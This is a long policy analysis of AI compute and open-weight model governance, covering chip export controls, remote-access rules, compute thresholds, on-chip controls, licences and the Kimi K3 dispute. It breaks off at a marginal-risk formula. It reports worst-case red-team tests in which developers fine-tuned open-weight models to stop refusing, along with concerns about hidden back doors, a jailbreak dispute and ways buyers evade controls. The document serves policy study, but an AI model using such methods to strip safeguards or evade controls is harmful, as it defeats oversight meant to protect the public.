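The United States began restricting advanced chip exports to China in October 2022 and has since changed the terms several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the US government got a 25% cut. The next month, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began to review applications case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States and required checks to stop outsiders from using the chips remotely, as well as independent testing. The change did not cover Nvidia's more powerful chips.

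The restrictions depend on the buyer as well as the destination country. In guidance issued on May 31, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. In November it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

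Chips are much harder to copy than files, but they are small, valuable and easy to mislabel. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a smuggling network that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. In about eight months, the network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination.

The smuggling network's $160 million was probably a small part of the trade. *No Red Flags*, a December article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimated that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. At $30,000 each, $160 million would have bought about 5,300 chips, or one in 200. Both conversions are rough, and newer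 chips draw more power, so the true number may be well below a million. But even a quarter of a million chips would be enough for several very large training clusters.

### Is renting a chip an export?

Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent computing power abroad instead of smuggling chips. The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had not treated cloud use, including renting computing power, as an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Shanghai that was not allowed to buy them. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that BIS was mapping these arrangements after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

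The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It restricts what buyers may do with exported chips, rather than simply declaring that renting out a chip is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. If the data centre takes on such customers later, that change of use also needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

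"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. By the formula above, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to do 10²⁵ operations, and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. They could train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in four or five months. The rule therefore allows serious work but not a frontier training run.

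A customer could try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the limit applies to the combined total if the data centres are networked to work as a unit. Unconnected data centres count separately, but they are poorly suited to a single large training run, in which chips constantly exchange results. They work well for running copies of a finished model, since each copy can work alone. The rule therefore restricts Chinese companies' training much more than their use of models. SemiAnalysis expects them to adapt by training at home and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary.

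The exemption for recommendation systems could also let companies get around the limits. A Chinese retailer or video company may still rent large numbers of chips to choose what its users see, and the same chips can train a language model. The data centre would have to find out what its customer was using them for.

The rule is on firmer legal ground than the June letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline, because it is based on a physical chip that somebody actually shipped. However, Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", which matters to data centres that relied on its old advice. Stan (2026) also reports, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never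 seen happen before.

Because the rule controls exports, it covers data centres overseas. The Remote Access Security Act would also cover remote access to chips in the United States. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act as upcoming legislation.

### Who checks the cloud customer?

The November rule requires a data centre to investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. Deliberately not finding out is no defence, because export law treats being aware that something is highly probable as knowing it.

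Some scholars want cloud companies to do this for everyone who trains advanced models, whatever their nationality. Ansari cites Egan and Heim, who compare the idea to banks' checks against money laundering. Ansari also cites a later paper by Heim and colleagues that gives cloud companies a broader role. The companies would protect the weights stored on their machines, keep records of large training runs, check customers' statements about those runs, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

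Checking customers is practical for large training runs, because a cloud company already negotiates with anyone who wants 10,000 chips for a month, and asking for ownership documents adds little work. These checks also intrude less than safeguard classifiers do, because enforcing a limit on training requires the company to know who the customer is and how many chips it is using, but not what the customer's employees type.

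The checks work less well against a customer who is trying to hide. The customer can rent chips through a shell company, or split the rental among several so that no single cloud company sees the whole project. A developer with its own data centre would be checking itself. The biggest developers are increasingly in that position, which is one reason to attach duties to the training run, whoever owns the machines.

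### Counting operations

Training-compute thresholds impose duties on developers but don't stop anyone from training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, applies from 10²⁶ operations. Developers above that threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A federal reporting requirement at 10²⁶ ended when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

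Regulators like thresholds because a developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, and because they exempt nearly every small company. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for what a model can do.

DeepSeek's V3 shows how large the gap can be. A common estimate of the computation needed for the main stage of training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

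where active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of them and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, the model that convinced many people that Chinese developers had nearly caught up. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. By the same estimate, it would have passed the EU threshold after 16 trillion tokens, but would have needed 160 trillion to reach California's. Later stages of training add to the total, but one of the strongest open-weight models in the world may well fall below the Californian line.

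Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold. Ansari summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to do this: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or use more computation when running the model. Distillation has a similar effect, because the developer benefits from a stronger model's training without repeating it.

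Using more computation when the model runs is the hardest of these to regulate. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that this might cut the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. None of the thresholds in Ansari's survey includes this computation, and a regulator could not easily add it, because the amount depends on how each customer uses the model.

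Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation each year, so a fixed compute threshold gradually becomes outdated. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators test models on a broad range of tasks and lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law, and it can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities justify it.

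Thresholds are worth keeping as a first filter, which is also Ansari's view. But a regulator that has to test models to know where to set the threshold is relying mostly on the tests.

### Controls inside the chip

Export rules and customer checks depend on people telling the truth about where chips are and who is using them. Some researchers would prefer to verify this information through the chips themselves.

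The basic tool is attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about itself and the software it is running. Nvidia has offered this since the H100, mainly so that customers can check that a cloud company isn't reading their data. Governments would use it for a different purpose and against the wishes of the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it.

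A location check builds on attestation. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai needs at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can lengthen the delay but not shorten it, so the test is hard to fool unless someone extracts the key. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can report where a customer's chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed to make location checks compulsory for exported chips.

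Location checks would help against smuggling but do nothing about rental, because a chip in Singapore passes the check no matter who uses it over the internet.

More ambitious mechanisms would limit what the chip can do. Al Ramiah and colleagues collect several of them in a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs:

- With offline licensing, a chip would stop after a set amount of work until its owner entered a new signed licence.
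- A cap on operations would block any training run above a certain size.
- A fixed set would let a chip exchange data quickly only with a small, permanent group of others, so that nobody could combine thousands into a training cluster.
- Model locking would tie a model to approved hardware, so that stolen weights would be useless elsewhere.

Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of this is not ready for use, particularly the parts that require hardware changes. Even a finished design would apply only to new chips. Chips already in data centres, including those smuggled to China, would keep working without it for years.

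A government that can switch off chips in a rogue laboratory can also use that power to shut down a foreign hospital's chips during a trade dispute. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation, but a compulsory off switch would give foreign customers a good reason to buy elsewhere.

### How much hardware does it take to run a model?

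To run a model at normal speed, a computer has to hold all its weights in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. The amount is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The number of bits per parameter determines how precisely the computer stores each weight. Developers often train models at 16 bits, and users can compress them to 4 with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB of memory, so it requires at least seven H100s, which have 80 GB each.

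| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Fewest 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | None: it fits on an ordinary laptop |
| Medium model | 30 billion | 15 GB | None: it fits on a good gaming card |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 203 GB | 3 |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Notebookcheck reported that Moonshot released K3's weights for free on Hugging Face. The files total about 1,560 GB because some of the weights use more than 4 bits, which raises the minimum to 20 chips. Users can't easily shrink K3 further because Moonshot already compressed most of it. The model also needs memory for the conversation it is processing.

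A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run K3, since each chip has 288 GB of memory, for a total of about 2,300 GB. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, concluded that no single server could hold the model, but that is true only of older hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a commercial service.

These figures assume normal speed. K3 needs all its weights in memory, but it reads only the active ones for each token, or about 52 GB at 4 bits. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory, which can read perhaps 500 GB a second, could produce at most about ten tokens a second without any AI chips. That is far too slow for a business, but it might be enough for a criminal who leaves the model running overnight.

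### The hosting company as a gatekeeper

Very few people own eight B300s, so most users of a downloaded K3 will depend on a company that can refuse them. That company has more control if it runs K3 itself and sells the answers, because it sees every request and could screen them with a safeguard classifier, as Anthropic does. A company that only rents out machines knows who its customers are and how heavily they use the chips, but it can't normally see which model they run or what they ask it. If the machine uses the privacy features that attestation supports, the company can't see these things even if it tries.

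Price won't stop a serious attacker. If a B300 chip rents for $5 an hour, eight cost $40 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. A hosting company's main defence is to know who its customers are, but it competes with other hosts, and a customer it rejects can try one of them, perhaps in a country with no rules on checking customers. The Open-Weight Paradox cites a count that found public cloud regions (areas where cloud companies group their data centres) with AI chips in 30 countries.

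The export controls don't close this gap either. They limit the computing power that Moonshot can get, but a company in Ohio or Munich can run K3 for its own customers on chips it bought legally. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues that a developer short of chips can publish its weights and let other companies distribute the model from their data centres. He says the controls make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers, though they aren't the only reason for it. The controls may therefore have encouraged the spread of models that no provider can withdraw.

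Smaller models don't need a cloud host. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on home computers, so no cloud company has records of their use. Limits on data-centre chips won't stop someone running an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and any hardware rule that did would have to cover ordinary consumer electronics.

### What the controls have achieved

Chinese developers are clearly short of computing power, and Chan says Chinese laboratories "talk about it all the time". Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it could not keep up with demand. The Open-Weight Paradox cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%. Some of that gap reflects higher American spending, and the Chinese figure probably omits smuggled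 chips, but the controls are very likely part of the reason.

The restrictions have not stopped Chinese developers from training strong models. DeepSeek built R1 under them, and K3 is close to the best American models on many tests. This could mean that clever engineering makes up for missing chips, or that the chips weren't really missing, given the scale of the smuggling and the years of legal rental. The November rule should help settle the question, because it closes the largest legal route. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, access to chips mattered a great deal.

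Early signs suggest that the rule has had an effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks. The delayed business may not be lost, and some of these customers may get licences, but the sum is large for companies in Singapore or Malaysia that were doing nothing illegal in October.

People evading the limits will adapt too. The Open-Weight Paradox quotes Sastry and colleagues, who expected that "squeezing one part of the supply chain puts pressure on other parts". Companies that can't get the best chips have a reason to buy larger numbers of worse ones and to support a domestic supplier. A Chinese laboratory that would have preferred Nvidia becomes a customer of Huawei, which uses the money and the feedback to improve its chips. The United States tries to slow this by also restricting the machines that make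 advanced chips, and so far Nvidia has kept its lead.

This is a serious long-term objection, because the controls depend on a few companies, most of them American or allied, making nearly all the good chips. If Huawei could supply laboratories in China and data centres in Malaysia with chips of similar quality, the US government could not block those sales by refusing licences. It would also lose the sales records, ownership checks and location reports it uses to find the world's largest training clusters.

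## Can the spread of downloadable models be restricted?

A developer publishes a model's weights as a file, a site such as Hugging Face hosts it, users download it under a licence, and companies build it into products. Someone can intervene at each of these steps, but the later they do so, the more copies they have to deal with. The file also changes hands much more easily than a chip, which passes through a factory, a shipper and a data centre, any of which can refuse to handle it.

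| Step | Who can intervene | What they can do | Who gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer or its government | Delay or forbid release | Users of similar models from other countries |
| Hosting | The hosting site | Limit downloads, remove files | Anyone with a copy from elsewhere |
| Licence | The developer | Forbid some uses, set terms for large companies | Anyone willing to break the terms |
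| Import and use | The user's government | Bar the model from agencies, contractors or products | Criminals and users abroad |

### Before publication

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of some AI models under export control. The AI Diffusion Rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An American laboratory that wanted to give a copy of such a model to a company in Dubai would have needed a licence, although companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries had broad exceptions.

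The rule exempted published weights because BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since foreigners could download the better model. A developer therefore needed a licence to send the weights of a stronger model to a foreign company, but not to publish them.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. The administration's June 2026 directive restricted the use of two hosted models but did not cover published weights. In 2024, NTIA had recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models and keep the option of restricting them later, which is still roughly the American position.

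China has drafted controls that would apply closer to the point when a model is published. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, an app or an API without triggering the controls. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

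This is almost the reverse of the American directive of June. China would let foreigners use its restricted models but would control who gets a copy. That makes some sense, because a company may never get back a model it has installed on a foreign customer's servers.

The draft wouldn't affect Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. But even simplified licensing could let Beijing stop the release of the next Kimi, a power that no other government has over a laboratory in China. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, and saw this as a reason for American companies not to depend on them.

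A developer can also hold back its weights voluntarily. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 in August as a hosted model and published the weights less than two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the delay to the cybersecurity risk. Z.ai says on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model's cyber skills had developed faster than it expected. A delay this short might let a few large companies scan their own code with the hosted model, but most of their customers would not have installed the fixes before the weights were published.

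### Gated downloads and takedowns

On Hugging Face, a developer can "gate" a model so that users have to log in, share their contact details and accept the terms before downloading it. The developer can approve users one at a time or automatically, though automatic approval is barely a check. Z.ai did not gate *GLM-5.3*.

In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of from a central site. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried copies, but it had no realistic way of reaching everyone who was sharing the torrent.

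To take down a model, a hosting site also has to find modified copies. It can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, but any change to the file changes its hash. Users often modify models, mostly to make them smaller. Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, found that one set of compressed versions had almost 75,000 downloads by September 2, about a week after the weights came out. If Hugging Face had removed the original that day, it would also have had to find the modified copies on its site, and it could not have removed copies on private servers or on Chinese sites such as ModelScope.

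The size of the largest models makes takedowns somewhat more effective. K3's files take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, and may take far longer if only a few strangers are sharing them. Someone with a passing interest in misusing K3 might give up, but a criminal gang or a foreign government would not.

### Downloads for verified researchers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to keep most models open. If a model exceeds defined safety thresholds but would clearly benefit science, only credentialed researchers could download it. They take the idea from biomedical archives such as UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American collection of genetic data. These archives check who applicants are and hold them to security standards.

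The trouble is that a single leak undoes the whole scheme. If each of *n* institutions has an independent chance *p* of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each institution with a copy of a model has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 institutions and 87% with 200. A trusted-access programme for a hosted model is safer in this respect, because its members have no copy to leak.

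Verified downloads could therefore work for a small group, but probably not for a whole research community. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers experiment on a model without receiving the weights. This seems the better option, because researchers could still study the model's internal workings on the developer's machines. UK Biobank now generally takes a similar approach, having researchers analyse its data on a cloud platform instead of downloading it.

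Either version depends on other developers doing the same. A developer that carefully vets biologists before letting them use its model achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one from Z.ai.

### What a licence can forbid

Many developers attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on military use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January. About 61% had permissive open-source licences, and only 21% had an acceptable use policy, a list of things users must not do with the model.

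Permissive licences leave little room for such a list. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the sample, gives everyone broad rights to use, change and pass on the model. It lists all the conditions for passing the model on, such as including a copy of the licence, and users don't have to accept anything before they start. A developer who separately posts a policy against weapons work is trying to forbid something the licence already allows. Alibaba is in this position. It releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has published a usage policy, but neither the licences nor the models' documentation mentions the policy.

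Developers can write their own licences that include the restrictions, as Meta did for Llama, but these are still difficult to enforce. US courts are sceptical of terms that users never had to agree to. Copyright may not protect the weights, since no human wrote them. In that case, the developer might only be able to sue people who had accepted the terms, and not someone who got the file from a friend. The developer would also have to find out about the misuse, which usually happens on a computer it cannot monitor.

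The pattern shifted in 2026. Google and Meta have adopted Apache 2.0, while the leading Chinese developers have made their terms more restrictive (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). The new Chinese terms mostly target companies that host models for others.

| Model | Which hosting companies | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot |
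| GLM-5.3 | Revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months | Pass a security review by Z.ai |

Kimi K3's licence exempts companies that use the model only internally or get it through Moonshot or its certified partners. Even so, the technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the previous generation, K2, only required large products to display the model's name.

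Z.ai's threshold affects only very large companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Earlier GLM models had the permissive MIT licence, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash still does. The clause Brand and Lambert quote lets Z.ai "reasonably" determine the scope and method of the review, so a cloud company cannot know in advance what it would involve. Zhipu is also on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that American firms generally need a licence to supply. An American cloud company might therefore need government permission to hand over technical details for the review.

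Terms like these are easier to enforce than a ban on misuse because there are few large hosting companies, they advertise which models they offer, and they have money to lose in court. On the day K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. That suggests at least some had made a deal.

Moonshot's terms seem designed to earn money, and they don't require hosts to screen requests for attack code. A developer could use the same kind of clause to require large hosts to run safeguard classifiers. This would give the developer back some of the control it gave up by publishing the model, though not over people who run it themselves.

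### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. Between those dates, people in Washington argued about whether to keep Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. On July 22, the day the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table", according to Stout.

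That month, Republican Senator Tom Cotton proposed a narrower measure. In a letter reported by Semafor, he urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ban government agencies and contractors from using Chinese models. Cotton worried about back doors, hidden behaviour that a particular input could trigger, and argued that auditing a model gives only limited assurance that it has none.

Industry replied with two open letters, which the Chinese commentary *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (Huxiu, 2026) describes. The Little Tech Association sent the first to the White House on July 22, with signatures from 179 founders and member companies. The association accepted that open models were part of China's competitive strategy, but concluded that the United States needed its own open models and continued access to everyone else's. It wanted safeguards that depended on a model's capabilities, its users and where they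 deployed it. Nearly half of the startups surveyed had built their products directly on models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other large companies published the second letter a few days later. It began with 25 signatories and had 133 by July 28, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. The signatories argued that open weights support competition and give customers control, and they wanted the government to deal with illegal copying through targeted legal measures. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, points out that the letter never mentions China.

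The signatories had commercial reasons for their position. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and startups save money by using free models. Anthropic competes with those models, so its absence isn't surprising. But the practical objection doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Once Moonshot had published K3's weights, the government could no longer prevent the model from spreading and could only tell Americans not to use it.

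### Who would obey a ban?

A ban on use would mainly affect companies that follow the law. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Someone willing to hack a bank is unlikely to obey the ban, and an attacker abroad may not be subject to it.

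Some otherwise law-abiding people would ignore a ban too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation prohibited. The survey covered AI tools in general, not downloaded models specifically, but an engineer running a prohibited model on a laptop would be even harder to detect.

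A ban makes more sense against risks to the users themselves. If a Chinese model has a back door, the company running it may be the victim, so it has some reason to cooperate with the ban. A company that builds its product on free models also has some reason to cooperate, because it could be in trouble if Beijing stops the releases or the developer starts charging.

The chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China focused on these risks in a report on November 20. They had spent seven months examining how companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. They compare these models to Huawei's cheap equipment, which spread through American phone networks despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment.

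The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but not a general ban (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

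The list matters because users can adapt and rename a model, then pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. A company can usually change models faster than a phone network can replace its masts, but it first has to know which model it is running.

Even if suppliers are honest, someone has to decide which models count as Chinese. Huxiu reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained its open model Inkling with help from the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. A rule that covered Inkling could affect much of the American open-model industry, but one that excluded it might miss a flaw passed on from Kimi during training.

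A proposal in Just Security largely avoids this problem by judging models on test results, whatever their origin. The standards agency NIST would write voluntary testing standards, and federal buyers would make them a condition of contracts, as they did with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information. This would be fairer than banning models by nationality and would also apply to unsafe American models. However, a model with a well-hidden back door might pass the tests, so there is still a case for keeping untrusted suppliers out of power grids.

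By early December no general ban had followed. The chairmen's recommendations are not law, and private companies may generally still use K3. On October 19 the House Select Committee on China welcomed a Department of Homeland Security order that bars DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' IT systems (House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)). The proposed No Adversarial AI Act would permanently bar federal agencies from buying or running models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to PYMNTS. Another bill, which advanced in Congress in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

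### What US law allows

The narrower measures are also easier to defend legally. A government can usually choose what it buys and what its contractors use, but it would have to overcome several legal obstacles to stop everyone else from downloading a free file.

Export law generally doesn't cover published software, which anyone can get and pass on without restriction. Oddly, a developer that publishes its weights for everyone is therefore in a safer legal position than one that shares them only with verified researchers. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List wouldn't help much either. As Stout explains, a listing restricts exports to the company but doesn't stop an American from downloading its models.

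The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad emergency powers over foreign trade. But it exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and courts relied on this exemption in 2020 to block parts of President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. The government could argue that a model is closer to a machine than to a film. It would have a stronger case for restricting a paid service or a business deal with Moonshot than for restricting the model file itself.

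Congress could pass a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, largely because TikTok collected data on Americans that China might obtain. A downloaded model running on an American company's own server doesn't normally send data to its developer, so the government would need a different justification, such as the risk of back doors.

The new law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is harder to make, since no person wrote them and nobody can read them as an argument, but researchers do publish and study them to learn how models work. A ban on Americans publishing weights would probably face a tougher challenge than a rule about which models a power company may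 use.

### Encryption or centrifuges?

The 2000 ruling came out of an earlier attempt to control software. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions. These controls failed to contain the technology. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which were exempt from the controls, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

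Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that weights are more like encryption software than uranium centrifuges. Inspectors can count centrifuges and trace their parts, but weights and encryption software are files that anyone can copy. He concludes that governments should focus on controlling hardware.

The comparison with PGP is convincing for small models that are already public, because they fit on a laptop, as PGP did, and nobody can recall them. It is less convincing for K3, whose weights would fill roughly a billion pages if printed as text. More importantly, K3 needs data-centre chips to run at normal speed. The file may spread as encryption software did, but access to the machines could be restricted, as it is for centrifuges.

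The comparison with 1990s encryption controls is weakest for unpublished models. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from a textbook, so governments were trying to contain something that people could easily recreate. Very few companies can train a model like K3, and each of them decides whether to publish. A government has a realistic chance of stopping a model from spreading if it acts before release and the developer is within its jurisdiction.

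The encryption controls partly worked. For years most people outside the United States used browsers with weak encryption, because that was the version American companies were allowed to export. But the controls didn't stop people who wanted strong encryption enough to look for it. Restrictions on downloadable models would probably work in much the same way, so they would be reasonably effective at keeping Chinese models out of the power grid but not at keeping them away from criminals.

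## What can rules on the weights themselves achieve?

Once a criminal has downloaded a model, the developer can't cut off their access, so the only protection left is whatever the developer built into the weights before publishing them. A law can require developers to build in such protection, test the model before publishing the weights, and keep the weights private if the results are bad enough.

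### Testing the worst copy

In an ordinary safety test, a developer sends its model harmful requests and counts the refusals. This reveals little about an open-weight model, since anyone can retrain a copy until it stops refusing. The developer has to estimate what the most dangerous modified copy could do, most directly by making one in private and testing it.

Before publishing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one through further training. The tests, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing requests, which barely affected its other abilities.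 It also trained the model further in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, on 264 competition puzzles.

In biology, the modified copy beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of the company's four benchmarks and lost on the other three. It was generally slightly better than the open models of the time. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, put it 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. The hacking training made almost no difference, and neither the copy nor o3 could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

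According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know before release whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model has High capability in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even a copy modified to simulate such an attack did not reach that level.

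A developer would have good reason to withhold the weights if a copy did reach High, unless equally capable weights were already public. It would also have good reason if its tests were too weak to rule that out, because it can't undo a release. OpenAI's tests could have missed something, since Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not put back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private machine, but would probably attract attention on a live target.

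Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. As of March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* later reported that the company had trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, had four outside organisations test Inkling, and concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. But it gives no scores and doesn't mention extra training in biology or hacking like OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell how close the models came to any limit.

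A law could require independent tests instead. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. In these audits, outsiders can modify the model as an attacker would.

### How much does one more model add?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk, as Anthropic did in the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak. For an open-weight model, the calculation is:

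marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

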